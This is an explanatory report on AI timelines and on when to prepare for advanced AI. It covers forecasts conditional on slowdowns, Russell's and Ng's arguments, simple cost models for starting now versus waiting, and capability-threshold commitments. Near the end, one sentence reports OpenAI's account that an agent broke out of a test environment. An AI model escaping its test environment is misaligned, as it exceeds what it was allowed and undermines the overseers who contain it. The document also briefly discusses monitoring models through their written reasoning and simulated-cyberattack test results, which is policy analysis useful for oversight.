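With a slowdown of this kind, the yearly chance of achieving general-purpose AI would be high while spending grew quickly and lower afterwards. A forecaster could therefore expect general-purpose AI within a few years and also think, without contradiction, that if it has not come by the early 2030s, it may take decades longer.

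### Dates that people can change

The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The group made this explicit in August 2026, after finding that its members had been treating the question inconsistently. In its November update, the group called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, steps that would violate this assumption and make its dates wrong.

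Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 if there is no slowdown, and a 25% chance of a slowdown strict enough to prevent it. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 0.6 = 45%. Readers who overlook the condition will think the forecaster considers the milestone likely by that date, when the forecaster considers it slightly unlikely.

Policy can affect the date as much as technical uncertainty does. On the faster trend, the time horizon reaches 2,000 hours 37 months after May 2026. If developers agreed after a year to halve the pace, the remaining 6.3 doublings would take eight months each instead of four. The total would rise to about 63 months, almost as long as on the slower trend, where each doubling takes seven months. A slowdown by one company would have much less effect if its competitors carried on.

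Forecasts can also influence these decisions. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper called a prediction's influence on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the king whose father abandoned him because of a prophecy and so helped to fulfil it. If governments believe that AI will surpass people in 2027, they may delay that date by restricting development, or bring it forward by racing to build such AI first.

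## How should people act on an outcome that has no date?

Nobody knows when AI will surpass people, but governments and companies still have to decide how to prepare for it. Russell argues that not knowing the date is no reason to wait.

### The asteroid and the e-mail

In a 2019 article, Russell imagines that astronomers have found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069. People would start an emergency project at once rather than wait until 2068, because nobody could say in advance how long the work would take. The right time to start depends on how long preparation takes as well as on when the problem will arrive.

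Unlike the asteroid, AI has no known date, so a comparison in *Human Compatible*, which the journalist Will Henshall retells in *Time*, fits better. An advanced alien civilisation e-mails humanity, "Be warned: we shall arrive in 30–50 years." The aliens get an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office and will respond when it returns.

Even with only a range of dates, people can work out how long they can safely delay. If the aliens will arrive in 30 years at the earliest and preparing for them takes ten, people can wait for 20 years, but if preparing takes 30 years or more, they should start today. Nobody can give an earliest possible date for AI that makes better decisions than people, because the necessary ideas could come at any time or might already exist. Nobody knows how long preparing for it will take either.

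The argument therefore depends on the premise that preparation may take longer than the warning allows. In 2023, Russell described this to Henshall as a race between general-purpose AI and a way to make it safe, and said what matters is which comes first. He thought general-purpose AI had become much more likely to do so.

Suppose AI takes 20 years to arrive on average, safety research takes ten years on average to succeed, and each has a constant chance of succeeding every year. The chance that AI comes first is:

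(1/20) / (1/20 + 1/10) = 1/3

If safety research starts ten years late, the chance rises to about 60%. If the research could succeed within months, the same delay would matter only if AI arrived during those ten years or very soon afterwards.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, gave the best-known argument for waiting. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he compared worrying about evil superintelligence with worrying about overpopulation on Mars, adding, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" Jezebel's *The case against killer robots* quotes a longer version, in which he accepts that Mars might be overpopulated in hundreds of years and says people will have to deal with it then. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), he also told an audience that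 talk of evil AI was distracting people from job losses, which he considered much more serious.

Yann LeCun took a milder position. According to the online discussion *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, he thought human-level AI would raise important issues once it was near, and that until then people should talk about them but not act.

The strongest case for waiting is that people who prepare early may prepare for the wrong thing, which is a risk even if AI that makes better decisions than people isn't centuries away. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the United Kingdom, where the government put an influenza pandemic at the top of its list of risks from 2008 to 2020. Its plans did not anticipate a disease spread by people without symptoms, and they worked badly against COVID-19.

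People who wait may also get better tools. Developers can now monitor many AI systems by reading the reasoning the systems write in ordinary language. In an interview summarised in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord calls this an extraordinary and unexpected advantage for safety. People making safety plans in 2015 could hardly have relied on it.

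Economists have a general theory of when it is better to wait. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies it to companies deciding whether to adopt AI. If a company can't recover what it spends on AI, a small expected profit is usually not enough reason to invest right away, because the company could learn enough by waiting to avoid a bad investment.

Premature rules have drawbacks too. Sarma and colleagues point out that rules tend to favour large companies, which can afford to comply, and that nobody can count the innovations people never attempted. They also warn that the possibility of a catastrophe can justify almost any amount of spending on precautions.

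Russell replies to Ng with the asteroid argument, that a distant problem can still need immediate work. He also argues that Ng's comparison with Mars is false, because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, while companies and governments are already putting enormous resources into more capable AI. He suggests comparing AI instead to a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, drink or eat on arrival.

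These are good replies to the claim that the problem is too distant to matter. Ng's "hundreds of years" was a confident forecast when he made it, and it is much harder to defend after the progress of 2026. But the replies don't answer the objection that people might prepare for the wrong thing. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path decades ahead, whereas Russell himself expected AI researchers to turn away from the kind of system that still leads the field.

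A better answer to the argument for waiting is that new information is useful only if it comes in time. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that people will probably stay uncertain about AI until the events are upon them, when only hasty and blunt responses are left. He compares a government that carries on as usual to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but acts as if it won't erupt because experts find that outcome credible too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar point by quoting two historians of science, who note that early research on global warming and the ozone hole predicted damage before anyone had detected it.

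### Start now or wait?

A simple model shows how these considerations trade off. Suppose AI will arrive in either 15 years or 40. Preparation takes ten years and costs 1 unit, and AI does 20 units of damage if it arrives before people are ready. People can start preparing now, or wait ten years to learn what kind of AI is coming. If they wait and AI arrives in 15 years, they won't have time to finish preparing.

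If they start now, a share w of the work will turn out to be useless. If AI arrives in 15 years, they suffer the same share of the damage. If it arrives in 40 years, they have time to redo the useless part at its original cost. The total costs are:

| | AI arrives in 15 years | AI arrives in 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Start now | 1 + 20w | 1 + w |
| Wait ten years | 20 | 1 |

If half the work is useless, starting now costs 11 instead of 20 when AI arrives early, and 1.5 instead of 1 when it arrives late. Starting now therefore saves 9 units in one case and loses 0.5 in the other. Let p be the chance of early arrival. Starting now is better if 9p is more than 0.5(1 − p), which means that p must be above about 5.3%. For any w, the condition is:

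p > w / (19 × (1 − w))

The 19 is the damage minus the cost of preparing. If the damage is only 3 units, it becomes 2, and waiting looks much better:

| Share of early work that is useless | Start now if p is above (damage 20) | Start now if p is above (damage 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 50% |
| 80% | 21% | never |
| 90% | 47% | never |

Useless work weakens the case for starting early much more than its cost alone would suggest, because it also leaves people unprepared if AI arrives early. Even so, when the damage from being unprepared is 20 times the cost of the work, a small chance of early arrival justifies starting unless most of the work would be useless.

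The model omits the possibility that AI arrives within ten years, before either plan is complete. If unfinished preparation is worthless, a 20% chance of such an arrival raises the p needed to justify starting now by about one percentage point. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the overall chance of AGI at about 20% by the end of 2039 and 40% by 2050. If these forecasts imply roughly a 20% chance that AI arrives too soon for either plan, and another 20% chance that it arrives when only the early starters are ready, starting now is better unless more than about 78% of the work would be useless.

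The damage figure is invented, and people who disagree about it will reach different conclusions from the same dates. The model also leaves out any harm that useless work might do. A bad law could do harm, and that would be a reason to require a higher p for passing a law than for funding research.

People can also take a middle course between starting now and waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* recommends that companies consider a pilot, a small project that teaches them something and leaves the larger decision open. Suppose a pilot costs 0.2 units and cuts the later preparation from ten years to five. People could then wait ten years, learn what kind of AI is coming and still be ready by year 15. The total cost would be 1.2 units whichever date was right. This plan is better than waiting without a pilot if the chance of early arrival is above about 1%, and better than starting now if more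 than a fifth of the early work would be useless. But a pilot can't shorten every kind of preparation. It might train the specialists who will be needed, but it can't speed up an experiment that has to run for ten years.

Individuals risk starting a long project and having AI arrive before it pays off. Ord thinks transformative AI has about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so a project that takes five years, such as a book, keeps about 80% of its expected value. If the book would otherwise do three times as much good as the best quick project, its expected value is still about 2.4 times as high. Ord wants different people to prepare for different dates, so that not everyone relies on the same forecast.

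### Which actions need a date?

Some actions are worthwhile whether AI surpasses people in 2030 or 2060. Sarma and colleagues include among them building the ability to test AI systems, technical expertise in government, and forums for international coordination. In April 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that the model completed a full simulated cyberattack in six out of ten attempts, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had completed none. Defenders could use that result immediately, whatever they believed about later systems.

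Mengesha and colleagues tried to find such actions systematically. They rated abilities that governments might need in a range of AI crises, without estimating how likely each crisis was. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every strategy they considered. This is only a first attempt, since they rated just 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice.

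Other actions are good or bad depending on the date. The United States still restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2026. If the decisive years are close, the restrictions deny China chips when they matter most. But the restrictions also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. Ord warns that by 2035 China would have had 13 years to do so and might even be ahead, in which case the policy would have backfired. He says the White House considered this danger when it drafted the controls but was focused on shorter timelines.

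A policy can also have parts of both kinds. Governments can wait for job losses before they pay for retraining, but Sarma and colleagues point out that the laws and agencies needed to deliver it take years to set up. If AI automated office work quickly, a government that had waited to set these up would leave people without support when they most needed it.

### Acting on abilities instead of dates

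A government or company can decide in advance what it will do when AI reaches a stated ability, whether that happens next month or in 20 years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this an if-then commitment. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help novices to make and use biological or chemical weapons, then its developer will add security measures, restrict its use and monitor it in real time.

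Thresholds have already changed what companies do. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI rated the model "High" under its safety rules, added safeguards and limited access to some of the model's abilities. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the higher "Critical" threshold, and described how new safeguards were affecting the pace of development.

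But in the April tests, Mythos Preview succeeded three times as often as GPT-5.5 without triggering any commitment, because Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic could still take precautions, but it had not promised any in advance. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a common minimum under which any successful run of the attack within a set computing budget would trigger stronger safeguards at every company.

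OpenAI proposed broader shared limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which it published on 30 November 2026. Developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. As a common measure, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

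perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of words or word fragments in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th one before seeing it. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. A better model might give it 1/5, for a perplexity of 5.

Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures but criticised this one. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that perplexity measures a model before reinforcement learning, which teaches it skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A limit on perplexity would miss those gains and could push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

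Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal also does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey, or what would happen if one did not. OpenAI says it paused work on its strongest models in September because an agent had broken out of a test environment, and that this put it at a competitive disadvantage. Such a disadvantage gives companies a reason to want shared rules, but it also gives each company a reason to break them if nobody is checking.

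Sarma and colleagues doubt that thresholds should trigger automatic responses. AI has passed professional exams and many other milestones that once seemed remarkable, but none of them changed policy dramatically on its own. People argued about what each result meant, and the right response depended on circumstances that nobody had foreseen. Sarma and colleagues would instead use thresholds to prompt a fresh assessment. This is more flexible, but it also lets governments put off acting. The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 foreign-policy experts (*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*). Only 5% expected domestic institutions to keep up with AI, and more than 70% thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change.

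A threshold must also leave enough time to respond. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a person 2,000 hours, and the length of task it can complete doubles every four months. If the response takes two years, that length will double six times in the meantime, so the threshold has to be set at 2,000 / 2⁶, or about 31 hours. If the response takes ten years, the length will double 30 times, and the threshold would have to be a task that takes a person less than a hundredth of a second. Thresholds can therefore be used for quick measures, such as restricting access to a model, but work that takes a decade has to start without one.
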